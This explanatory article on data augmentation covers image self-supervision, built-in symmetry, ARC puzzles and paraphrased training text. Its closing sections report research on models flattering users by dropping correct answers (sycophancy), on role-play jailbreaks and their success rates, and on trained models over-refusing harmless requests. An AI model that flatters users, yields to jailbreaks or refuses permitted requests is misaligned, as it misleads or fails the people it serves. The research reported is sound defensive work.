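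How much data is enough also depends on the size of the network. The gap between the original version and the best version without colour changes was 0.6 points for the two smallest networks, 1.1 for a larger one and 1.5 for the largest. Moutakanni and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which gets worse as networks grow unless the data grows too. Longer training made the networks trained without colour changes worse on the small dataset, but narrowed their gap to the original version on the larger datasets.

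A network trained with the shared version still has some invariance. The researchers altered each of 100 pictures in 16 ways and measured how similar the 16 representations were. The average cosine similarity was 0.69 for the original version, 0.64 for the shared one and 0.56 for plain crops. Measured relative to the similarity of unrelated pictures, it fell only from 2.69 standard deviations for the original version to 2.44 for plain crops. So these networks seem to have learned much of the invariance from varied data. The experiment shows that the loss need not enforce colour invariance, but it cannot show that a good representation could do without that invariance.

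Crops also remain in all four versions, and as in SimCLR the network has to match them even when they show different parts of a scene. To measure how much this matters, Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026), in *Two Global Crops Suffice*, trained a large vision transformer on the 1.28 million ImageNet photographs with DINO's loss and kept the colour changes on throughout. A linear probe reached 72.6% when the network was trained on two large crops from different places in each picture, but only 38.5% when it was trained on four copies of a single crop that differed only in colour and similar properties.

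They also tested whether the network's representation of a point on one animal, such as an ear, could locate the same point on another. The share of points located correctly fell from 31.2% to 20.1% when the crops no longer came from different places. Adding eight small crops to the two large ones raised linear probe accuracy from 72.6% to 79.3% but hardly changed point matching. When every crop covered the same share of the picture, the best share was 40% for naming objects and 60% for matching points.

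The network trained on plain crops therefore still learns by matching views, but it learns to ignore which part of the scene a view contains rather than the view's colours. This invariance needs less expert knowledge. Moutakanni and colleagues point out that cropping and masking only hide some of the data, so they could work for 3D medical scans, graphs or time series, where there may be no known equivalent of colour jitter.

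### Predicting what is missing

Another family of methods learns representations without training views to agree. A masked autoencoder cuts a photograph into patches, for example 196, and typically hides three quarters of them. An encoder processes the 49 visible patches, and a smaller network, the decoder, uses the encoder's output to predict the pixels of the other 147. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and true pixels. After training, researchers discard the decoder and keep the encoder.

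This loss does not push colour out of the representation. If the visible half of a tulip is yellow, the hidden half is probably yellow too, so recording the colour improves the prediction. Collapse is not a danger either because, as Balestriero and LeCun note, the network has to recover the original input, which it could not do from a constant output.

The loss also rewards detail that few tasks need, such as the position of every blade of grass behind the tulip. In linear probes, representations from such methods have scored well below those from view matching, and they are competitive mainly after fine-tuning.

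I-JEPA (image-based joint-embedding predictive architecture) predicts a representation of the hidden part of an image instead of its pixels. One network processes the visible region, and a slowly updated copy of it processes the whole image. A predictor receives the first network's output and the location of a hidden region, and is trained to reproduce the copy's output for that region. The copy's output can leave out details such as individual blades of grass, so the predictor does not have to guess them. But because the target is now learned, collapse becomes possible again, and the slow copy helps to prevent it.

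With linear probes on ImageNet, a masked autoencoder reached 78.0% and I-JEPA 79.3%, both using very large networks trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs. Moutakanni and colleagues reached 84.0% with a smaller network trained on plain crops, but they used 14 million pictures. I-JEPA reached only 71.3% when it trained on the same 14 million with a still larger network, and it scored 55.3% on species recognition, compared with 75.1% for the plain-crop network. The runs differ in more than the method, but matching views remained a strong training signal even without hand-made colour changes.

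Hiding patches does not automatically produce a good representation. When Sunagad and colleagues trained with only DINOv2's masked-patch loss and no matching of crops, a linear probe reached 9.4% accuracy. The predictive methods also use some augmentation, since both the masked autoencoder and I-JEPA train on randomly cropped and resized images.

### What current image models do

DINOv3 keeps the crops and masks of DINOv2. Siméoni and colleagues took two large and eight small crops of every picture and, half of the time, hid between 10% and 50% of the patches in a large crop. They also randomly stretched or shrank the coordinates that encode each patch's position, by a factor of up to two. This augments the positions rather than the pixels, and makes the network more robust to changes in image resolution and shape.

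Their largest network trained for a million steps of 4,096 pictures each, or about 4.1 billion pictures counting repeats. A tenth of the steps used only ImageNet photographs. The other 3.7 billion pictures came from a pool of at least 1.689 billion, so each came up about twice on average. *Growing to See* (2026) trains a smaller network with DINOv3's public recipe for ImageNet, which goes through the 1.28 million photographs about 200 times. Fresh random changes can add a lot of variety to a picture that comes up 200 times, but not to one that comes up twice.

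The ImageNet recipe keeps the full set of colour jitter, greyscale, blur, solarisation and flips. This is weak evidence of how useful those changes were in the billion-picture run, because Moutakanni and colleagues found them most useful at ImageNet's scale.

LeJEPA simplifies the defence against collapse, but whoever trains the network still has to choose the views and so decide what they have in common. Its theory applies to any views that share some meaning, including masked, cropped, blurred or recoloured copies, successive moments of a video, and recordings from different sensors.

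Balestriero and LeCun also give a reason not to rely entirely on someone else's large dataset. They trained networks directly on a small collection of galaxy images. With one labelled image per class, their best network scored 31.1%, while a small DINOv3 network that had never trained on these images scored 30.2%. The lead is small, but DINOv3 had trained on a far larger collection.

### Exact symmetries: build them in or train on copies?

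Colour changes are only approximate symmetries, but others are exact. For example, a protein keeps its shape when rotated. A designer can train an ordinary network on randomly rotated copies of each protein or build the symmetry into the network's layers. With enough data, the designer might do neither.

A well-known example of training on transformed copies is AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts the 3D structures of proteins and the molecules they bind to. Its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, gave each building block of a protein its own frame of reference, which rotated with the protein. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, replaced this part with a network that works directly on atom coordinates and has no rotational symmetry built in. The new network learns to recover the true positions of atoms from noisy ones.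 In each training step, the main body of the model processes 256 inputs, and the new network trains on 48 copies of each input's structure, or 12,288 in all, each randomly rotated and shifted and with noise added. Because the main body runs only once per input, the copies add relatively little computation.

AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than AlphaFold 2, but so much else had changed that the comparison cannot isolate the effect of dropping built-in equivariance to rotations and shifts. The team had already found that removing most of the complexity from AlphaFold 2's structure module lowered its accuracy only modestly. They found that the new model did not need this equivariance, and leaving it out made the model simpler.

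Mirroring a molecule, however, can change the correct answer, because many molecules have left-handed and right-handed forms that behave differently. A mirrored copy that kept the original label would be mislabelled, like an upside-down 6 still labelled 6. AlphaFold 3 still got the handedness wrong in 4.4% of cases on one benchmark.

Built-in symmetry has clearer advantages in smaller experiments. *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks* (Vadgama, Islam and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of one network on objects given as points in 3D space. All versions had shift symmetry built in, but only some also had rotation symmetry. The table compares a version with rotation symmetry and one without. Lower is better in the first row and the last two.

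| Task | Rotations built in | Shifts only |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules: error in predicted dipole moment | 0.010 | 0.022 |
| Object parts, standard pose: accuracy score | 84.3 | 85.2 |
| Object parts, random rotation: accuracy score | 84.2 | 31.6 |
| Human movement, usual orientation: error | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Human movement, random rotation: error | 5.4 | 52.7 |

The freer network was slightly better on objects in their standard pose, but rotating the test objects ruined its performance and left the other network's unchanged. Widening the freer network until each pass through the data took about ten times as long raised its scores by at most about a point, so the problem was not that it was too small. The networks with stronger symmetry also needed fewer training examples, and the movement task had only 200.

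However, the main comparison does not include a network trained on rotated copies. The comparison shows that a network needs some source of rotational symmetry if the test objects can be rotated, but not that building it in is better than augmentation.

Vadgama and colleagues also found that exact symmetry could be too strict. A rotation-equivariant network cannot determine which way up an object normally stands. Supplying that direction as an extra input raised the score on object parts from 84.3 to 85.4 in the standard pose and by about as much on rotated objects.

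### The comparison at scale

In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) did include augmentation. Their networks predicted how three to ten solid objects would move as they fell and collided. Turning, shifting or mirroring the whole scene, including the direction of gravity, transforms the correct prediction in exactly the same way. The study compared an ordinary transformer, the same transformer trained on transformed copies of the scenes, and a transformer with the symmetry built in.

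One experiment fixed the amount of computation and varied the number of distinct examples by a factor of 100,000. Each example was used once in training with the largest dataset and about 600,000 times with the smallest. With small datasets, the ordinary transformer did much worse than the equivariant one, but augmentation with transformed copies closed the gap. With the largest dataset, augmentation made no difference, because each example was used only once anyway.

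The equivariant transformer was still ahead at that end. In a second experiment with practically unlimited data, it had about half the error of the ordinary transformer at every level of computation tested. Brehmer and colleagues suggest that an equivariant network needs fewer training steps to find a good function because it starts from a smaller set of possible functions.

The formulas they fitted to their results give an idea of the size of this advantage. If C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, the best achievable errors are about

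ordinary: 1.03 / C^0.268, equivariant: 0.14 / C^0.236.

At 10¹⁸ operations these are 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ and 0.8 × 10⁻⁵. The ordinary transformer would need about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, 12 times as many, to match the equivariant one.

In practice, much of that saving could disappear. Graphics chips run ordinary transformers very efficiently, but the equivariant transformer's many small operations leave the chips partly idle. Brehmer and colleagues report that two networks with the same nominal number of operations could differ tenfold in actual training time. They also studied only one problem, with at most 10¹⁹ operations, about a millionth of what the largest language models of the time used.

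Evidence from other fields is mixed. Vadgama and colleagues cite materials science work in which very large networks without built-in symmetry matched or beat equivariant ones, and a particle physics study that found no clear advantage for equivariance.

### Small datasets and large ones

When the dataset is small, the designer has to supply the symmetry. Training on transformed copies can work as well as building the symmetry into the network, if training lasts long enough, and it is easier to add to an existing program. Built-in symmetry is safer when the system may receive unusual inputs, because it holds for any input. Colour changes and similar augmentations are also most useful with small datasets, because the network trains on the same few pictures hundreds of times.

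With a very large dataset, transformed copies add little, and hand-made colour changes become nearly optional for photographs. The reason to build symmetry into a network is then to save computation, which works only if engineers can make the equivariant network run fast enough. Similarly, in ordinary image networks, built-in flip invariance caught up with augmentation only as the dataset grew.

A network can learn only the variation in its training data, even when the dataset is large. According to *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022), a network's size, the amount of data and the training recipe can affect its equivariance more than its design does. Still, networks of every design were less equivariant on new data than on their training data.

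The paper attributes much of the remaining error to aliasing, which occurs when a layer shrinks a picture without smoothing it first. If the layer keeps every second pixel, the row 0, 1, 0, 1 becomes 0, 0, but the same row shifted by one pixel becomes 1, 1. Aliasing affects even networks designed to be equivariant, so neither extra data nor a symmetrical design guarantees that a network will give the same answer when the picture moves slightly.

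## Does augmentation help with abstract puzzles and language?

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019, consists of puzzles that each give only a few examples. Each puzzle shows two to seven pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver then receives a new grid and has at most two attempts to produce its partner with every cell correct. The grids have up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. Each puzzle has its own rule, so practice on other puzzles helps only indirectly.

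### Turning a whole puzzle

Quarter-turns and mirroring give eight versions of a grid. If black, which is usually the background, stays fixed, the other nine colours can be swapped around in 9! = 362,880 ways. Together these give 8 × 362,880 = 2,903,040 versions of one puzzle, though many are identical when the puzzle uses few colours. A puzzle with three colours besides the background has 9 × 8 × 7 = 504 different recolourings and at most 8 × 504 = 4,032 versions.

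The program has to change every grid in the puzzle in the same way, including the answers. Here a block marked A falls to the bottom of the grid, and the same example appears again after a clockwise quarter-turn:

```
             Input      Output

Original     . A .      . . .
             . . .      . . .
             . . .      . A .

Turned       . . .      . . .
             . . A      A . .
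             . . .      . . .
```

The "fall down" puzzle has become a "fall left" puzzle. An invariant solver would give both puzzles the same answer and get one of them wrong. The solver needs to be equivariant, so that turning the puzzle turns its answer. If D stands for the demonstrations, x for the new grid, S for the solver and g for the transformation, the requirement is

S(gD, gx) = g S(D, x).

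Turning only the new grid would not work, because the demonstrations would still show blocks falling down.

Extra versions of a puzzle cannot resolve an ambiguity in its demonstrations. Suppose that in every demonstration the blocks fall down and the grid has a wall along its bottom edge. The rule could be "fall down" or "move towards the wall". Turning the puzzle changes the direction of movement and the position of the wall together, so the turned version doesn't show which rule is right.

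Recolouring also needs care. *On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026) describes experiments on a one-dimensional version of ARC, where each grid is a single row of cells. The program recoloured each example in a puzzle independently, which is safe if only the arrangement of the cells matters. But some rules depend on a marker colour that must be the same in every example, and for these the program used the same recolouring for all the examples in a puzzle.

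### Training on a puzzle's own demonstrations

In test-time training, a program adjusts a model's weights after the test puzzle arrives, using only that puzzle's demonstrations. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) applies this to language models that read the grids as text. With three demonstrations, the program holds out each one in turn and trains the model to produce its output from the other two. It can also swap the order of those two to make six exercises, then rotate, mirror and recolour the grids to make more, up to 250 per puzzle. Training changes only a small set of added weights, and each puzzle starts with a fresh set.

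The researchers tested a model with one billion weights on 80 puzzles. The full method solved 29, about six times as many as the same model without test-time training. Without the transformed copies, it solved 13, so the copies accounted for most of the gain. The researchers had used these 80 puzzles to choose some of their settings, which may have raised the full method's score, but hardly by enough to explain a gap of 16 puzzles.

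Transformations can also help when the model answers. The program gives the model several transformed versions of the puzzle, reverses the transformation on each answer, and submits the most common results. This is the orbit average from the first section, with a vote in place of the average because coloured grids cannot be averaged. If the model were perfectly equivariant, all the reversed answers would agree and voting would change nothing, so a gain from voting is evidence that the model is not perfectly equivariant.

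*Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) reports that voting across transformed versions of a puzzle multiplied accuracy on ARC's private test puzzles by 2.6, and test-time training then multiplied it by another 3. Akyürek's group found that no single transformation helped much, but voting across several helped a lot. Their two-stage vote first picked the three most common answers within each transformation, then the two most common overall. It scored close to what they would have achieved by choosing the right answer every time any version produced it.

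*Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) uses transformations for a third purpose, to choose among candidate answers. The model gives each candidate a probability in several versions of the puzzle, and the program multiplies these probabilities. For example, a candidate with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.125, while one with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05 scores about 0.04. The program therefore favors answers that are reasonably probable in every version.

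Test-time training and voting raised the score of a model with eight billion weights from 18.3% to 47.1% on all 400 public evaluation puzzles. In its review of the 2025 results, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC competitions, attributes the winning entries of 2024 and 2025 to deep learning combined with test-time adaptation and data augmentation.

### Small networks and a thousand copies

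In June 2025 the Singapore laboratory Sapient published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with only 27 million weights. It solved 41% of the public evaluation puzzles after training on about 1,000 puzzles. Its designers credited this result to its brain-inspired structure, which has one part for slow planning and another for fast, detailed computation.

When HRM answers a puzzle, it receives only one grid and an identification number, without the demonstrations, so it must have learned during training which rule belongs to that number. The training program therefore includes the demonstrations of the test puzzles, though not their answers. It makes up to 1,000 versions of each puzzle and gives every version its own number.

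ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports experiments that changed one part of the model at a time. Replacing the brain-inspired structure with an ordinary transformer of the same size lowered the score by only about five percentage points. Letting the network revise its answer repeatedly mattered much more, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Augmentation also improved performance significantly, but 300 versions per puzzle did nearly as well as 1,000, and 30 came within 4% of the best score. This fits the theorem of Tahmasebi and colleagues that a modest random selection of transformations can give most of the benefit of a very large set.

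The augmented versions mattered more in training than in voting. A network trained on many versions lost little accuracy when it voted over fewer of them. ARC Prize did not establish whether the rotations or the recolourings accounted for most of the benefit.

In another test, the researchers trained HRM only on the demonstrations from the 400 evaluation puzzles, leaving out 560 other puzzles. The score fell from 41% to 31%, so most of the original score came from training on the demonstrations of the puzzles HRM had to solve. In effect, HRM does test-time training from scratch, and augmentation supplies nearly all of its examples.

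The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a simpler successor to HRM with seven million weights, also trains on 1,000 versions of each puzzle and gives the most common answer. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, reports that TRM scored 44.6% on the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from 2025, compared with 40.3% and 5.0% for HRM. TRM won the first-place paper award in that year's competition, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

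*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) measures the effect of voting separately. Voting over 1,000 versions of each puzzle raised the share that TRM solved on its first attempt by 10.75 percentage points, compared with answering the original version once. ARC Prize found that voting had a limited effect in HRM, but it mostly compared large votes with smaller ones, and even a small vote can correct many mistakes.

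When the researchers replaced a puzzle's identifying number with a blank or a random one, TRM solved no puzzles. A network that had learned a general procedure for finding rules would not depend on that number. TRM has learned a rule for each numbered version of a puzzle, much as Moskalev's augmented network learned separate features for each orientation of a digit.

Augmentation did not prevent overfitting on Sudoku. Jolicoeur-Martineau started with 1,000 puzzles and made 1,000 valid rearrangements of each. A four-layer network trained on them solved 79.5% of new Sudokus, while a two-layer network solved 87.4%. Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes the gap to having too little data for the larger network. The million rearranged puzzles were apparently much less useful for training than a million different ones would have been.

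### ARC in late 2026

Large general-purpose models have since solved nearly all of these puzzles. On the ARC Prize leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 98.5% and 93.8%.

Progress was just as fast in the annual competition, where programs must run offline on limited hardware. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Four teams passed 85%.

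One top entry shows how the methods have changed. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several copies of a language model independently write and test programs that carry out a puzzle's rule. Another step inspects the solutions and revises the answers. The model can run a program for "fall down" on every demonstration and discard it if it gets one wrong, since a single failure proves the program is wrong. Voting across rotated puzzles gives only indirect evidence that an answer is right. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices together, so it isn't clear how much the testing contributed.

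Augmentation remains standard for small networks trained from scratch. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) still uses 1,000 versions of each puzzle, made by rotating, reflecting and recolouring the grids, and also shifts the training grids within a 30-by-30 frame. Networks of this kind remain well behind. Faisal reports that the competition's public leaderboard included a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2.

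### Which changes leave a sentence's meaning alone?

No similar list of safe transformations exists for language. Mirroring a sentence makes it unreadable, and swapping the nouns in "the dog bit the man" changes who bit whom. Replacing words with synonyms is safer but unreliable. A "chilly" reply means much the same as a "cold" one, but a "chill" and a "cold" are different ailments. Deleting "not" can reverse the answer.

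Akyürek's group tried test-time training on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 difficult language tasks such as matching brackets and ordering adjectives. They could not rotate or recolour the examples, but they could shuffle them, because the order of the examples in a prompt doesn't affect the right answer. Each task came with ten labelled examples. A model with eight billion weights got 50.5% right when it only read the examples in its prompt, 55.7% after training on them in one order, and 57.8% after training on 40 shuffled orders.

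Shuffling added about two points, far less than rotating and recolouring did on ARC. Accuracy rose by at least two points on 12 of the 27 tasks and fell by at least two on two others. On the task of evaluating true-or-false expressions, it fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that their method works better on tasks that involve finding a pattern than on tasks that need step-by-step calculation.

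### Facts in a single wording

Paraphrasing a text is the nearest equivalent of rotating a photograph. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested how paraphrasing affects a language model's knowledge. They wrote biographies of invented people, so that the model could not have learned the facts elsewhere, and trained it on all the biographies. They then trained it to answer questions about some of the people and tested it on the others.

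When each biography appeared in only one wording in the training data, the model could reproduce the text but could answer hardly any questions about the people in the test, even after further training on questions. When each biography appeared in several wordings, with the sentences in different orders, the model could answer most of the questions.

Suppose a language model's only training text about an invented woman reads "Mara Lindt was born in Graz on 4 May 1981. She studied chemistry. She works for a shipping firm." The model can use everything before "shipping" to predict that word, including the birthday and the chemistry degree. Of these cues, the question "Who employs Mara Lindt?" contains only the name. If other versions of the text put the employer first, or put a different sentence before it, the name is the only cue that always works, so the model learns to attach the employer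 to the name. Probes of the model's internal activity showed that varied wording did lead it to store facts with the person's name.

This resembles colour distortion in SimCLR, which made an easy clue unreliable so that the network had to use a better one. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend using a small language model to rewrite training text before a larger model learns from it. This matters most for facts that appear in only one document, because popular facts already occur in many wordings.

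A rewriting model can introduce errors, however. If it turns "joined the firm in 1998" into "has worked at the firm since 1998", it adds the claim that the person still works there. A wrong paraphrase is a mislabelled copy, and if the fact is rare in the training data, there may be no other text to correct it.

### Training a model to ignore the user's opinion

Language models often change a correct answer when the user favours a wrong one, a tendency called sycophancy. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) treat the user's opinion as a nuisance factor and train the model to answer as if the user had not given it.

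Their data consists of pairs of prompts. A "clean" prompt asks a multiple-choice question, such as the sum of 2 and 2. A "wrapped" prompt asks the same question but adds that the user likes one of the wrong options. The researchers compared two ways of using the pairs:

- Bias-augmented consistency training first records the model's own answer to the clean prompt, then trains the model to give that answer to the wrapped prompt.
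- Activation consistency training leaves the answers alone and trains the model's internal activity on the wrapped prompt to match its original activity on the clean one.

The first method is close to FixMatch, in which a network's guess about a mildly altered picture becomes the label for a heavily altered one. The second minimises

E[ ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖² ],

where h is the activity of the model in training, h₀ is that of the model before training, and the average runs over the layers and the words that both prompts share at the end. Because h₀ never changes, the model can't reduce this loss by collapsing to a constant output.

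The table shows how often three models avoided the wrong answer the user had suggested, and how accurate they were on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, when the user expressed no opinion.

| Model and measure | Before | Matching answers | Matching activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, avoided the suggestion | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B, exam accuracy | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B, avoided the suggestion | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
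| Gemma 3 27B, exam accuracy | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, avoided the suggestion | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, exam accuracy | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

Both methods improved the two Gemma models by about 11 to 12 points without reducing their accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash was less sycophantic to begin with and gained less. Matching its internal activity brought no clear improvement and lowered its accuracy by 2.5 points.

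It matters that the target answers come from the model itself. When the researchers trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its exam accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. But a model trained on its own answers can't learn anything better than its existing behaviour. If its answer to the clean question is wrong, training makes it give that wrong answer more consistently.

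The drawbacks were clearer when Irpan and colleagues used the same methods against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as role-play. They trained the model to refuse a disguised request if it had refused the plain one. Matching answers cut the success rate of one set of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the share of harmless, suspicious-looking requests that the model answered also fell, from 98.1% to 73.1% on one test and from 89.5% to 77.9% on another. Each test had only about 100 prompts, and such requests are unusual in everyday use. With matching activity, the model still answered 95.2% of the requests on the first test, but the attacks' success rate fell only to 52.2%.

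This probably happened because every disguise in the training data covered a harmful request, so the model could learn to refuse because of the role-play instead of learning to ignore it. Ibrahim's image networks may have failed in a similar way when coloured light appeared with only some of the training classes. The researchers had deliberately left out ordinary training examples of suspicious-looking requests that should be answered, and they expect that adding them would reduce the unnecessary refusals.

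### When the opinion is evidence

A model can safely ignore a user's opinion only if the opinion adds no information about the right answer. Formally, p(y | x, c) = p(y | x), where x is the question, c is the cue (here, the user's opinion) and y is the answer. This holds for practical purposes when the question is 2 + 2, because the model is already certain of the answer, but it may not hold for a hard question.

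Suppose a question has four options, and the model on its own gives option A a probability of 60%, B 30%, and the other two 5% each. The user prefers B. If the user is right with probability r, and otherwise picks evenly among the three wrong options, Bayes' rule multiplies B's 0.3 by r and A's 0.6 by (1 − r)/3. A user who guesses at random is right a quarter of the time, so their opinion changes nothing. At r = 0.4, A and B become equally likely. If the user is an expert who is right 90% of the time, B rises to 92%, and a model that still answers A is making a mistake. The calculation assumes that the user and the model don't tend to make the same errors.

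One example prompt from Irpan's group illustrates the difficulty by adding the cue that a maths expert usually picks a certain answer. The researchers removed the effect of such cues on a small model by copying in its internal activity from the clean prompt, and it avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time instead of 49%. That is an improvement when the supposed expert is wrong, as in this test. The suggestions in the sycophancy experiments were also wrong, in both training and testing, so the scores don't show how the trained models respond to a user who is right.

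Other personal details more clearly change the right answer. A user who mentions an allergy needs different medical advice, and one who wants help arguing for a view needs the model to take that view into account. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might learn to ignore too much and that their tests were not exhaustive. One way to check for this would be to mix in prompts where the added detail should change the answer. Leave-one-out contrastive learning similarly kept a separate record of the angle that the rest of the network learned to ignore.
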